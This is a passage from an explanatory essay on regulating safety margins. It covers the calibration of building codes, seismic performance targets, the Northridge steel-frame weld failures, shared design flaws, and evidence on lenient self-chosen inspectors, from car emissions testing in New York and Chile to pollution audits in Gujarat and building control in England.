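Devanney's account of the *Erika*, which broke up off France in 1999, illustrates how a standard can create a risk it does not cover. Tankers used to fill empty cargo tanks with seawater to stay stable, then pump the oily water overboard. International rules began to require separate tanks for seawater, and customers pressed owners to convert older ships early. The oil film in a cargo tank slows rust, so a tank that carries only seawater needs a protective coating. Coating costs about $6 a square metre in a new ship but more than $40 in an old one, so coating a big tank in an old ship can cost more than half a million dollars. The rules did not require the coating, and Devanney knows of no owner who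 paid for it.

The *Erika*'s owners converted two tanks in 1990 without coating them, and French investigators concluded that corrosion in those tanks had made the disaster inevitable. Devanney estimates that without the conversion the ship would have released about 2,000 litres of oil a year in its ballast water. The wreck spilled 30 million litres, as much as the rule would have prevented in 15,000 years.

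### A guide to choosing

| Instrument | Conditions that favour it | How it fails | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | The firm knows its risks better than officials do, could pay for the worst plausible accident, and would still exist when victims sue | Firms with few assets, or hard-to-trace harm, take too little care | Proof of assets; compulsory insurance; a minimum standard |
| Insurance | The insurer can inspect the margin, would bear most of the harm, and has enough accident records to set a price | Premiums ignore the margin, cover is too small, or a loss pays better than staying safe | Minimum cover by law; regular inspection; a share of each loss left with the firm |
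| Minimum standard | The danger is well understood, projects are similar, and inspectors can check them cheaply | One figure fits some projects badly, firms choose the cheapest way to comply, or the figure is left to them | Liability for harm even when the firm complied; a figure set by someone else |

A regulator can start by comparing the firm's assets with the harm it could do, since this is the easiest condition to check. If the assets are well below the harm, liability alone will not be enough, however good the courts are. The regulator can then check whether an inspector could see the margin at a reasonable cost. If so, a standard is enforceable and insurers can base premiums on inspection results. If the margin cannot be seen once the work is finished, as in a concrete frame, the inspection has to happen during construction.

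Adding one instrument can make another easier to use. In the two-builder example, with a 5% chance of detection, it took a fine of about £32m to deter B from breaching the strict standard. If clients accepted bids only from firms with at least £200m of their own assets, B would have to raise more capital or drop out, and a fine of £13m would deter every remaining bidder. In North Carolina, where the state's boiler insurance covers up to $50 million of equipment breakdown, the Hartford company also carries out the official inspections, according to NC OSFM's *Boiler and Machinery*. An inspector can then check the legal minimum and collect the information the insurer needs in one visit.

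Instruments can also weaken each other if they are combined carelessly. If an insurer that never inspected covered both builders in full, a collapse would cost neither of them anything. Each would save the full £3.22m by ignoring the standard, and the fine needed to deter them would rise to about £64m. A government that makes insurance compulsory should therefore either require the insurer to inspect the margin or leave the firm to pay a substantial part of any loss.

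## Setting the required margin, and guarding against a flaw that every design shares

Whichever instrument a government chooses, somebody usually has to set a number for the margin. In the two-builder example, the regulator could calculate it from a failure curve. People who write real codes seldom have such a curve, so they mostly rely on calibration. They measure how reliable existing good designs are, then choose the numbers in the standard so that new designs are about as reliable.

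### How American engineers calibrated their building rules

Until the 1960s American codes set the safety margin with a single factor. In NIST's *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, the engineer Bruce Ellingwood gives the example of a rule that keeps the stress in steel below 60% of its yield stress, a safety factor of 5/3. He writes that nobody knew what chance of failure this allowed, and that factors had generally been falling for a century. In 1979 he and three colleagues began replacing such factors, and the National Bureau of Standards, the federal laboratory now called NIST, published their results in June 1980.

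Their main complaint was that a single factor applies equally to predictable and unpredictable loads. If a heavy concrete roof and a light one both meet the same rule for the same snow, the heavy roof is safer because most of its load is its own weight, which engineers know far better than the snow load.

A simplified example with invented figures shows how calibration corrects this. The first step is to collect data on loads and strengths. Suppose the spread is 10% of the average for the strength of floor beams, 10% for the floor's own weight, and 25% for the weight of its contents. The second step is to compute the reliability index of floors that meet the old rule, using the formula for the gap between average strength and average load.

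| Floor (total load 100) | Strength under the old rule | Reliability index | Chance of failure | Strength for an index of 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy: own weight 80, contents 20 | 167 | 3.48 | 0.025% | 154 |
| Light: own weight 20, contents 80 | 167 | 2.55 | 0.53% | 181 |

The third step is to choose a target. If engineers are content with the old floors overall, the average index of about 3.0 is a natural choice, which means a 0.13% chance of failure. The last step is to solve two equations for the factors that give both floors the strength to meet this target, which are 1.45 for the floor's own weight and 1.9 for its contents. The new rule requires less strength in the heavy floor and more in the light one. Together they need less than 1% more strength than before, and their combined chance of failure falls by half.

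The bureau's rule has one more part, a resistance factor below 1 that reduces the calculated strength to allow for weak material and imperfect theory. For ordinary floors it reads:

resistance factor × strength ≥ 1.2 × own weight + 1.6 × contents

Multiplying both sides of the example's rule by 0.84 gives almost the same numbers as the team's. That is partly luck, because the team used much more detailed statistics. Engineers call this method load and resistance factor design. The load factors are the same for every material so that an engineer can combine steel and concrete in one building. The committee for each material chooses its own resistance factors.

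The team calculated the index for typical members in steel, concrete, aluminium, masonry and timber. It ranged from 1.5 for some metal parts in tension to more than 7 for certain masonry walls, but many beams and columns fell between 2.5 and 3.0. The team used these results to choose three targets. The last column gives the chance of failure each target would imply on the normal curve, for a single member rather than a whole building.

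| Loads acting together | Target index | Implied chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Own weight with contents or snow | 3.0 | 0.13% |
| Own weight, contents and wind | 2.5 | 0.6% |
| Own weight, contents and earthquake | 1.75 | 4% |

The lower targets for wind and earthquakes came from existing practice, and the team did not claim to have justified them. They noted that the lower targets did not seem to be causing problems in buildings, perhaps because the simple calculation methods overestimated the loads. They asked the profession to show that the methods did overestimate the loads, explain why less safety was appropriate, or raise the requirements.

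Separate factors also catch a danger that a single factor hides. In one of the bureau's examples, a structure's weight presses down on its windward edge with a stress of 400 pounds per square inch while the wind pulls up with 500. The net pull of 100 is half the material's tensile strength of 200, so the factor of safety appears to be 2. But a 20% higher wind load doubles the net pull to 200, which is the material's limit. The new rule counts 90% of the weight and 130% of the wind, which gives a net pull of 290, so the design fails.

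The rule entered the national load standard in 1982 and had barely changed two decades later. Calibrating it to existing practice made it easy to accept, since the team expected the new designs to be much like the old ones overall. But if price competition has already reduced the margin, calibration preserves the reduced margin, as happened with the common tanker rules. The data used for calibration also go out of date. Nowak and Iatsko (2017), in *Revised load and resistance factors for the AASHTO LRFD Bridge Design Specifications*, point out that the factors for American bridges rested on statistics from the 1970s and early 1980s, and propose new ones.

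### Checking the target against costs

A regulator can check a calibrated target by comparing the cost of more margin with the expected loss it would prevent. The margin should rise until the next pound spent would save less than a pound of expected loss. In the two-builder example, the first million pounds of margin saves £3.9m of expected loss, the second £2.4m, the third £1.4m and the fourth only £0.9m, so the best amount to spend was £3.22m.

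The expected loss has to include deaths. Suppose £100m of the £500m lost in a collapse is property and the rest is 80 deaths, valued at £5m each. A regulator who counted only the property would require no margin, because even the first pound spent on it would reduce the expected loss by no more than a pound. The value placed on a life is the amount a society will spend to prevent one expected death, and people disagree about it. If a life is valued at £2.5m, the best amount to spend on margin is £2.2m, and at £10m it is £4.4m.

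With this failure curve, the optimal chance of failure is proportional to the cost of reducing it. If halving the risk cost a tenth as much, the optimal chance of collapse would be 0.04% instead of 0.4%. This is a good reason to make the joints of a steel frame stronger than its beams, because a joint costs little compared with the damage its failure can do. The bureau's report describes an earlier proposal for steel buildings that set the target chance of failure about 300 times lower for connections than for members, a figure its designers chose arbitrarily. The same reasoning could support a higher target chance of failure in earthquakes if resisting violent shaking is expensive.

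Code committees rarely do this calculation. In an article published by NCSEA, the American council of structural engineers' associations, an engineer complains that nobody is expected to weigh costs against benefits for ordinary buildings, and that committees often settle for compromises between makers of competing materials.

### What the minimum accepts

The bureau's load rules are now part of ASCE 7, a standard of the American Society of Civil Engineers. *From the Code of Hammurabi to Current California Legal Precedent* (Perry, Fierro and White, 2017) quotes the targets in the commentary to the 2010 edition, ASCE 7-10. These targets allow an ordinary building a 10% chance of collapse and a 25% chance of causing serious injuries, including deaths, in the most severe earthquake that designers have to consider.

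If such severe shaking occurs on average once in 2,500 years, a building has a 2% chance of being exposed to it within 50 years and a 0.2% chance of collapsing in it, though weaker and more frequent earthquakes add to the risk. But an earthquake shakes many buildings at once. If 1,000 ordinary buildings exactly met the target of a 10% chance of collapse and were all exposed to the most severe shaking, about 100 would collapse on the same day.

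Buildings near active faults may not even meet the target. *Improving Performance of Buildings in Very High-Seismic Regions*, a study for the Federal Emergency Management Agency, modelled about 800 designs that follow the current code. The code already requires more strength where stronger shaking is likely, but the calculated chance of collapse still rose with the shaking. The researchers concluded that the required strength may have to increase in these regions, where nearly 43 million people live.

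In *Earthquake Engineering in an Aggressive Legal Climate*, Osteraas (2020), an engineer at the consultancy Exponent, writes that engineers and the public understand these rules differently. Engineers would consider it a great success if a major earthquake caused no deaths from collapse, even if many buildings were beyond repair. The public tends to think that a building is either safe or unsafe, and that one built to code should come through undamaged. Osteraas expects that owners who did not want to pay for extra strength before an earthquake will sue their engineers after it.

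The target is published only in a technical commentary that few buyers read. Perry and colleagues, two engineers and a lawyer, describe developers who plan to sell quickly and press their engineers to design to the minimum. An engineer who recommends more may lose the job to one who does not. Perry and colleagues advise engineers to predict in writing how the building would perform in three sizes of earthquake, and to have the developer choose a target in writing. The document protects the engineer, but it would help later buyers of the flats only if they saw it too.

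California courts may not accept the minimum as enough. In 2003 an earthquake brought down the roof of a commercial building and killed two women. The owners knew the building was weak, but a local ordinance gave them until 2018 to strengthen it. A jury ordered them to pay $2 million, and in 2010 an appeal court ruled that complying with the ordinance was not a complete defence.

### Designing buildings that people can use again

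Some engineers want codes to go beyond preventing collapse and aim for "functional recovery", which means making a building usable again within an acceptable time. Ryan Kersting, who chaired a planning committee on the subject, says that today's minimums "are intended to enable evacuations but do not guarantee reoccupancy", as Barrett reports in *Community Resilience Is Now at the Center of Modern Model Building Code*.

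Osteraas gives the main argument against this. Most buildings will never experience a major earthquake, so on strictly economic grounds he would concentrate on preventing collapse and accept damage to property. The cost-benefit test can settle the question for each place. Suppose the extra strength needed for faster recovery adds $500,000 to the cost of an office building and would save $10m in repairs and lost use after a major earthquake. If the chance of such an earthquake during the building's life is 10%, the extra strength saves $1m on average and is worth buying. If the chance is 2%, it saves only $200,000, which is less than it costs.

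In 2018 Congress told NIST and FEMA to study the question, and they published their recommendations in 2021. According to the tracking site Bill Sponsor, the Senate passed a bill on 5 January 2026 that would direct the federal earthquake agencies to carry out the recommendations that apply to them. The bill, the *National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Program Reauthorization Act of 2025*, cites an estimate that earthquakes cause $14.7 billion a year in damage to the country's buildings. In July 2026 the House Science Committee approved its own version, which would extend the programme to 2031 and have NIST assess the gaps in the country's resilience.

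The Senate bill does not itself require anyone to build differently, so new rules would have to come through the building codes. According to *2026 NEHRP Recommended Seismic Provisions*, a conference session of the American earthquake engineers' institute (EERI), the federal programme's 2026 recommendations are expected to feed into the 2028 edition of ASCE 7, which would in turn feed into the 2030 International Building Code. States and cities would then have to adopt the code.

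### When every design has the same flaw

Calibration sets the chance of failure for each building, but it doesn't determine how many buildings might fail together. Suppose 100 buildings each have a 0.4% chance of failing during their lives, so the expected number of failures is 0.4. If they fail independently, there is a 67% chance of no failures, a 27% chance of exactly one, and less than a 0.1% chance of four or more.

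Now suppose the structures fail only because of a shared flaw. There is a 1% chance that an assumption used in all 100 designs is wrong, and if it is, 40% of them will fail under the same conditions. Each structure still has a 0.4% chance of failing, so its reliability index and the expected number of failures are unchanged. But there is now a 99% chance of no failures and a 1% chance of about 40. A disaster of that size can overwhelm hospitals, repair firms and insurers that could easily handle one collapse. The same arithmetic applies to any products that rely on one assumption, including AI systems with the same safeguards.

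A good record is also less reassuring if the buildings might share a flaw, because they are more likely to stand for decades without a single failure than buildings with the same average risk that fail independently. When a failure does appear, it matters more. Suppose each structure has an independent 0.4% chance of failure, and there is also a 1% chance that they all share a flaw. If an inspector picks one structure and finds that it has failed, the chance that the flaw exists rises from 1% to about 50%. Every other structure then has roughly a 20% chance of having failed or of failing in the same conditions, so all the owners should inspect immediately.

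### The steel frames at Northridge

Something close to this happened in Los Angeles on 17 January 1994, when the Northridge earthquake cracked a type of steel frame that engineers had thought among the best for resisting earthquakes. In a welded steel moment frame, rigid joints between beams and columns resist sideways forces, so the building needs no diagonal braces and can have open floors. Engineers expected the steel to bend a long way before it broke. Instead, welds fractured, usually where the bottom of a beam meets a column, and some cracks ran through the column. Many of the buildings showed no outward sign of damage.

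Hamburger (2000), in *A Policy Guide to Steel Moment-Frame Construction*, reports that the city ordered inspections of nearly 200 of these buildings in the areas of strongest shaking. According to the first reports, almost all were damaged, but many of the supposed cracks turned out to be imperfections from the original construction. About a third had real earthquake damage, with more than 90% of it in about 30 buildings. Osteraas puts the number of fractured frames across greater Los Angeles at about 100, none of which collapsed. Exactly a year later, an earthquake in Kobe, Japan, caused similar damage. Inspectors also found fractures in the San Francisco area that probably dated from a 1989 earthquake.

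Nearly all these buildings had the same joint. FEMA's *State of the Art Report on Past Performance of Steel Moment-Frame Buildings* records that designers routinely specified it from 1970 to 1994, and that the Uniform Building Code prescribed it for earthquake regions from 1985. Osteraas says virtually every engineering office in California used it.

Hamburger identifies several causes that built on one another. The joint concentrated stress at some of its weakest points, and there were signs of this in early research. As labour became more expensive relative to steel, engineers saved money by using fewer connections and larger beams and columns, so each connection had to carry more. Fabricators adopted a faster welding method that sometimes produced welds more prone to cracking, and inspections were often inadequate. Steelmakers also began to supply stronger steel than designers had specified.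 This didn't necessarily add margin, because a stronger beam pulls harder on its welds before it bends, so the weld may break first.

Engineers had a warning before the earthquake. In the early 1990s the researcher Michael Engelhardt reported tests in which the connections broke suddenly. Osteraas says the profession generally dismissed the warning because the joint was widely used and had a good reputation. Earlier tests had used small specimens.

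After the earthquake, FEMA concluded that the code for this type of building had "effectively been invalidated" (*Improving the Performance of Steel Moment Frame Connections*). It paid for most of a six-year, $12 million research programme that tested hundreds of material samples and large assemblies. The programme ended in 2000 with four volumes of guidance on new buildings, strengthening old ones, repair after earthquakes, and quality control in construction. One of the volumes was FEMA's *Recommended Seismic Design Criteria for New Steel Moment-Frame Buildings*. By then, building codes already included many of the recommendations.

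### Were incentives to blame?

Cost pressure clearly made the damage worse. Using fewer connections and welding faster visibly saved labour on every project, but the loss of strength stayed hidden until a severe earthquake. Designers also had little reason to try another joint, because the code specified which one to use and an alternative would have needed extra testing and approval.

Designers believed the joint was among the safest available, and the record does not show them knowingly trading safety for money. A builder who had to pay for all the damage would probably have chosen it too. Designers did not expect the stronger steel, and nobody was saving money by making the weld weaker relative to the beam. Competition between firms may help explain why the joint became standard before 1985, but not why they all used it afterwards, because the code required it. The main problem was the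 mistaken belief that the joint was safe, which people then relied on more heavily as they looked for savings.

Comparing frames that have a few large connections with frames that have many small ones, under the same shaking, could show how much the savings mattered. If the frames with fewer connections fractured more often, the savings did real harm. If both kinds fractured about equally often, the joint itself was the main cause.

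### Defences against a shared flaw

Redundancy means giving a structure more than one way to carry its load. Suppose either of two frames can hold up a building alone, and each has a 5% chance of failing in a severe earthquake. If they fail independently, both fail in 0.25% of such earthquakes. If both have the same bad joint, the figure could be close to 5%, so the spare frame adds little protection. Using many connections still helps when only some of the welds are poor, and designers lost some of that protection when they cut the number of connections.

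Varied designs limit how many structures one mistake can affect. If the 100 structures used four different joints, 25 of each, and each joint had its own 1% chance of a flaw, the expected number of failures would still be 0.4. The chance that at least one joint was flawed would rise to about 4%, but a single flaw would cause about 10 failures instead of 40. However, each joint gets less testing and less experience in use. Variety also does not appear by itself. California's designers had settled on one joint long before the code prescribed it, because it was cheap and familiar.

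Full-scale testing can reveal a shared flaw directly. Osteraas calls every building an untested prototype for earthquakes, since a real earthquake is the only full test most will ever get. A laboratory cannot shake every building, but it can test full-size joints. If a flaw would break 40% of joints under severe loading, testing five gives a 92% chance of breaking at least one. The test joints need welds like those ordinary crews make on site, because carefully made laboratory samples could hide the problem.

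Individual builders have little reason to pay for such tests. If each failure in the example costs £500m, the 1% chance of a flaw costs the whole group £200m on average. Five tests would be worth about £184m to the group but only £1.8m per building, assuming that finding the flaw in time prevents the whole loss. A £10m programme would be well worth it for the group, but no single builder would pay for it. A public body or an industry levy therefore has to fund it, preferably before the joint becomes standard, whereas FEMA's programme came after the earthquake.

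### Do codes grow too strict?

Critics object that every failure leads to more rules and hardly anything removes them. Maison and Dal Pino (2026), in *Human Factors in Building Code Expansion*, count about 280 pages of engineering rules in the 1967 Uniform Building Code and more than 2,000 in today's codes and the standards they refer to. They have served on code committees, and say that members fear leaving something out far more than requiring too much. Committees patch old rules instead of rewriting them, later members forget why a rule exists, and researchers gain prestige when their work enters the code.

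Villaverde and Portillo (2004), in *Problems Associated with Current Overly Prescriptive Seismic Codes*, argue that long codes can make buildings less safe. California's earthquake recommendations filled seven small pages in 1959, while the earthquake section of ASCE 7 filled 111 larger ones by 2002. In their view, detailed instructions let poorly trained engineers produce designs by computer for very low fees, which leads to rushed work. Portillo had lost clients to such competitors, so he had an interest in the argument. Villaverde and Portillo want codes to state the required performance and leave the method to the designer, which would allow more varied designs but make each one harder to check.

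Suppose a regulator in the two-builder example fears blame for a collapse far more than blame for excessive margin, so it counts all the losses from a collapse but only a tenth of the cost of extra margin. It would require £7.8m of margin instead of £3.2m, and the extra £4.6m would prevent only £1.8m of expected loss. The total cost to everyone would be £8.0m, well above the lowest possible £5.2m but still below the £10m that results when builder B chooses the margin.

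Page counts are weak evidence that this has happened, because a longer code is not necessarily stricter. Some pages let engineers use less material if they calculate more carefully, and factors of safety fell for much of the century in which the codes grew. The 1980 calibration deliberately kept the rules short. It found that the Canadian way of combining loads could require 14 separate checks and the European way 32, and it used six.

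Maison and Dal Pino propose that committees start each revision by looking for rules to delete, and pass new ones only if the benefit clearly outweighs the added cost and work. Committees could apply that test more fairly if they published the reliability index and the cost behind each rule. The masonry walls that had an index above 7 in 1980 would have been an obvious place to look for savings, while FEMA's models suggest that buildings near active faults need more strength.

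## Making the checkers independent of the people they check

A committee can set the right reliability index and still get weak buildings if nobody catches the firms that ignore it. In the two-builder example, the fine needed to deter cheating depended on the chance of detection, which the regulator controlled. In many industries, the inspected firm can lower that chance because it chooses and pays its own checker.

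### What a lax checker is worth to a builder

Suppose breaching the strict standard carries a £10m fine, and two inspection firms compete to approve buildings. The strict firm catches half of all breaches and the lax one catches one in a hundred. If builder B hires the strict firm, the expected fine for a breach is £5m, so B obeys the standard at a cost of £3.62m. If B hires the lax firm, the expected fine is only £0.1m, so B leaves out the safety margin and its total cost is £2.10m.

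B would therefore pay up to £1.52m extra for the lax firm's approval. Even builder A, which has more to lose from a collapse, would save £0.53m by using that firm. Under the same law, B's building has a 2% chance of collapse if the lax firm inspects it and 0.4% if the other inspector does.

Inspection can become lax without anyone taking a bribe. An inspection firm that fails buildings loses clients, and one that works quickly has lower costs and can charge less. Shipyards put the same pressure on classification societies over tanker steel. The effect is hard to measure in construction, because few buildings collapse and nobody re-inspects most of the others. Car inspections give better data, because there are millions of them and each has a recorded pass or fail.

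### Car inspections in New York and Chile

New York State fixes the price of an emissions test. The price was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere when Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied the market in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013). Garages could not compete on price, but they could by passing cars more easily. Most also sold repairs, which came to more than $2,200 a year for one ordinary family car. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

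Bennett and colleagues used 28 million car tests at more than 11,000 stations from 2007 to 2010. They compared pass rates by the number of rivals within 0.2 miles of each station, adjusting for the area and the car's make, model, age and mileage. The average pass rate was 93%, and each extra rival raised it by about 0.09 percentage points. That means each extra rival led a station to pass about one in 80 of the cars that would otherwise have failed.

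Busy districts might have better-kept cars, or mechanics there might learn tricks from one another. The researchers looked for groups of cars and stations where competition should matter more or less:

- **Fleet stations.** Some 442 stations tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and had no customers to lose. They were no more lenient where other stations were close by. They actually passed fewer vehicles there, by about 0.8 points for each neighbour. Competition cannot explain that, so fleets are an imperfect comparison.
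- **Cars that are harder to fake.** A mechanic can hide a fault by clearing the car's computer, which then needs many miles of driving to complete its self-checks. The test allowed two incomplete checks on cars up to model year 2000 but only one on newer cars. An extra rival raised the pass rate of the older group by 0.25 points and had almost no effect on the newer one.
- **Luxury cars.** Their owners are less likely to switch garages, and competition had no clear effect on their results.
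- **New stations.** Garages in their first year need customers most. An extra rival raised their pass rate by about 0.29 points, compared with 0.07 at established garages.

The model-year comparison is the most convincing because cheating suddenly became harder with the 2001 models, and drivers would not have started looking after their cars better at the same point.

The effect of one more rival is still small, and research in Chile suggests why. The Chilean transport ministry decides how many inspection firms serve each area and awards ten-year concessions to the lowest bidder. Stations may not repair cars or advertise. In *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) studied 13 local markets outside Santiago where the ministry added a firm. They tracked cars at least ten years old by number plate through more than 15 million inspections.

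This let them compare the same car at the same station before and after the rival arrived, so a change in the mix of customers could not explain the result. The 49 markets that gained no new firm served as a control group. The ministry added the firms mainly because there were more cars on the road, so the existing stations had not chosen when to face competition.

| Outcome | Change after a new firm entered |
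|---|---|
| Cars passing the emissions test | Up about 5 percentage points, from 90% |
| Cars passing the safety check | Up about 5 points |
| Cars passing the whole inspection | Up about 10 points |
| Length of an inspection | Down about 26%, from 25 minutes |
| Fine particles in the local air | Up about 20%, fading after two years |
| Road accidents | No clear change |

A rise in the pass rate from 90% to 95% halves the share of cars that fail the emissions test. Pass rates began to climb about six months before the new station opened. The existing firms knew it was coming and seem to have been building a reputation for easy passes.

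Most of the change came when a market went from one firm to two, and later entrants added little. This fits the New York result, because most drivers there already had many garages to choose from. Barahona and colleagues applied Bennett's method to Santiago, which has many stations, and also found almost no effect. But there were signs of cheating there, including test readings bunched just below the limits, so a small effect from one more competitor can mean that the market is already lenient.

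One rival can be enough to make leniency profitable. Suppose two stations split a town's 10,000 cars equally and charge $20 a test, so each earns $100,000 a year. If one becomes lenient, 2,000 drivers switch to it, which brings in another $40,000. It also risks losing its concession, which costs it $15,000 a year on average, so it gains $25,000 overall. Its rival is left with $60,000 and can raise that to $85,000 by becoming lenient too. Both then earn $85,000, which is $15,000 less than if both had stayed strict. A station with no rival tests all 10,000 cars whatever it does, so it would lose $15,000 by being lenient and gain nothing.

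Barahona and colleagues thought two firms might avoid this trap by tacitly agreeing to stay strict, but the firms in the Chilean towns did not. Government agents visited the stations every week without warning, and the ministry rotated the agents to keep them from becoming friendly with the staff. Over ten years the ministry ended three concessions for issuing certificates without inspecting the vehicles.

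Parts of the study are less certain than the pass rates. The estimated effects are smaller and noisier if the statistical model leaves out a separate trend for each station. The air pollution result comes from only seven markets with a new firm, and it faded while pass rates stayed high. A 20% rise in all fine particles is also a lot to attribute to looser tests on old cars.

Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) write in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities*, another version of the study, that giving each market to one firm "proves effective in reducing approval rates". In all 13 events a firm was added, so they are assuming that removing firms would have the opposite effect. That is plausible, but a town where drivers are used to easy passes may not return to strict testing at once. Using the same assumption, they calculate that vehicle emissions in Santiago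 are 31% higher than they would be with a single inspection firm.

A single firm could also overcharge or give poor service. In Chile the bidding fixes the price, and Barahona and colleagues found no sign that competition improved cleanliness or kept more inspection lines open. Competition did shorten inspections, but even if all of that was better service, they value it at only about $3 per inspection. Ireland, Portugal and Spain already give single firms the right to inspect cars. Where that is politically impossible, they suggest assigning each driver to a station and taxing those who want to switch.

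### Factory audits in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) directly tested keeping many checkers but not letting clients choose among them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* describes their two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996 the state had required its most polluting factories to hire a certified auditor to measure their pollution three times a year. A team could audit no more than 15 factories a year, nobody could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certificates for false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while taking the readings properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking them all.

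The researchers took all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions and assigned about half of them at random to a new system:

1. A lottery decided which auditor each factory had to use.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within two weeks and without warning.
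4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges also took surprise readings at a sample of these factories, so the researchers could compare reported pollution with real pollution under both systems.

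Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit, many of them just below it. The new system cut false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly when the factory had not chosen them. So the improvement did not depend on finding better auditors.

Factories under the new system then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread in the readings. The researchers measured this in a separate survey about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest factories cut the most because they had the most to fear from honest reports. The regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as closing factories or cutting off their power, for those far above the limit.

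The experiment introduced all four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If nobody repeated the readings, an auditor could take a higher fee and still invent them. With re-checks alone, factories free to choose their auditor would still have reason to pick a lenient one. Assigning auditors by lottery would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring. Pay for accuracy seemed to help in the second year, but that evidence does not come from the experiment's random assignment.

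Each audit cost about 21,000 rupees more than before, roughly $420 at the time, plus the cost of the re-checks. About 30% of factories filed no report in a typical year under either system. The experiment lasted two years, which may be too short for auditors and factories to find new ways of colluding.

### A cut-price review in Florida

An honest checker may still lack the time or money to do the job. On 15 March 2018, an unfinished concrete footbridge at Florida International University in Miami fell onto a road that was open to traffic, killing six people. The NTSB reported in 2019 that the designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, had underestimated the load on a joint between a diagonal member and the deck and overestimated the joint's strength.

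Florida required an independent firm to review designs of this kind. FIGG chose and paid the reviewer, Louis Berger. Louis Berger first offered to do the work in ten weeks for $110,000, and the two firms settled on seven weeks and $61,000. The reviewing engineer told investigators that he had originally suggested analysing the joints, but that FIGG had not agreed to the time and money needed. He analysed only the completed bridge, not the stages of construction, and the joint failed during construction.

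The fee fell by 45%, and the engineer said the scope was narrower than he had proposed. A full-price review might still have missed the mistake. Louis Berger also lacked the state's qualification for reviewing this type of bridge. When large cracks appeared near the joint, FIGG, the builder and the university all knew about them, but the road stayed open.

The bargaining still shows the problem with letting a designer buy its own review. FIGG needed an approval, and a $61,000 review satisfied the state as well as a $110,000 one would have. The extra $49,000 would mainly have protected the people under the bridge, who had no part in the negotiation. At Quebec, Cooper's fee was also too small for him to check the data behind the design.

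### Who inspects buildings in England

English building control inspectors check that building work meets the national regulations. This was the job of local councils until the Building Act 1984 let developers hire a private inspector instead. Many private firms entered the market after 1997, and about 80 now compete with close to 250 council teams.

The fire at Grenfell Tower in 2017 killed 72 people. The public inquiry blamed, among many other things, "the introduction of commercial interests" into building control. Private inspectors' interest in winning and keeping clients conflicted with their duty to the public, and competition put councils in the same position. Many clients, contractors and architects had come to see inspectors mainly as a source of advice.

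Competition from private inspectors was only part of the problem at Grenfell. The council owned the tower and its own inspectors checked the refurbishment, so it would have had a conflict of interest even without private inspectors.

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry asked the government to appoint a panel to consider whether people with a commercial interest should do building control work at all. Judith Hackitt, who had led the official review after the fire, chaired the panel. It concluded in May 2026 that nobody designing a system from scratch would let developers choose their own regulator (Building Control Independent Panel, 2026).

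The panel described how competition for clients weakens the checks. Private firms can set fees too low to pay for proper inspection. Some inspectors visited standard houses only when they were finished, and missed structural defects. In 2012 and 2013 the government dropped several rules requiring builders to notify the council at key stages, which made it easier for clients to ask for fewer visits.

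Enforcement is weaker still. Only a council can serve a formal notice ordering a builder to stop or correct the work. A private firm that needs one must hand the project back to the council and lose the client. The panel had heard that some firms delay doing this. Councils then inherit problem sites without warning, and often lack the staff or lawyers to act. Councils also had to take over projects from private firms that went out of business after pricing their work too low.

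Since the Building Safety Act of 2022, developers of the tallest residential blocks and other higher-risk buildings have had no choice of inspector, and a national Building Safety Regulator decides whether their work complies. For all other buildings, the panel proposed replacing the councils' legal role with a smaller number of public Building Control Bodies, each covering a wide area. The new bodies would examine a project before work began, decide who inspected it, and issue the completion certificate. The panel set out two versions:

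- **Option 1.** The new bodies also employ inspectors who visit sites, and share this work with private firms. They would need strict internal separation so that they did not keep the best jobs for themselves.
- **Option 2.** The new bodies do only the legal work, and private firms and council-owned companies carry out the visits. The panel preferred this version, because a body that does not compete for visits can allocate them fairly.

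Under both options, the new body would eventually assign inspectors according to competence, capacity and risk. During a transition, developers could name a preferred inspector, but the body would make the final decision. If it nearly always agreed, lenient inspectors would keep winning work much as before. The government could monitor this by publishing how often the body refuses a developer's request, and whether the inspectors whom developers request most find fewer faults than others on similar sites.

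The panel also recommended measures that could start before the new bodies are set up. Private inspectors would get the power to issue stop and compliance notices, so they could act against a builder without handing the project back. National rules could set minimum inspections for standard houses and extensions, covering foundations, drainage and key structural points. These minimums, together with standard fees, which the panel thought worth exploring, would stop inspectors competing by visiting less often.

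The UK government's *Building Control Independent Panel report* (2026), published the same day, accepted the panel's diagnosis but promised only further analysis of its recommendations, with consultation where needed. In October the housing minister Florence Eshalomi said, in an answer published as UK Parliament's *Sewers* (2026), that the full response would come "in due course" and that £55 million was already available to build up the inspection workforce.

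Asked whether inspections make builders comply with the drainage rules, Eshalomi said the department had made no specific assessment, though officials were now working on one. A random sample of repeat inspections, like those in Gujarat, would answer that question for drains and anything else an inspector can still see.

On 7 December 2026 the government opened a wider review of the building safety system, led by Jennifer Rubin. The review will consider the approval stages for higher-risk buildings and how the rules affect the supply of homes, according to the housing ministry's press release *Government launches review of building safety system* (MHCLG, 2026). Rubin's final report is due in September 2027, and ministers may wait for it before deciding who should choose inspectors for other buildings.

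### What private checkers offer

England could not simply abolish private inspection. The Building Control Independent Panel reports that the country is already short of around 2,000 inspectors and expects another 1,500 to retire by 2035, while the government wants 1.5 million new homes. Councils cannot match private salaries and lose newly trained staff after a few years. Developers often chose private firms for their speed and flexibility. A large firm also has enough sites to keep a specialist busy, which a small council does not.

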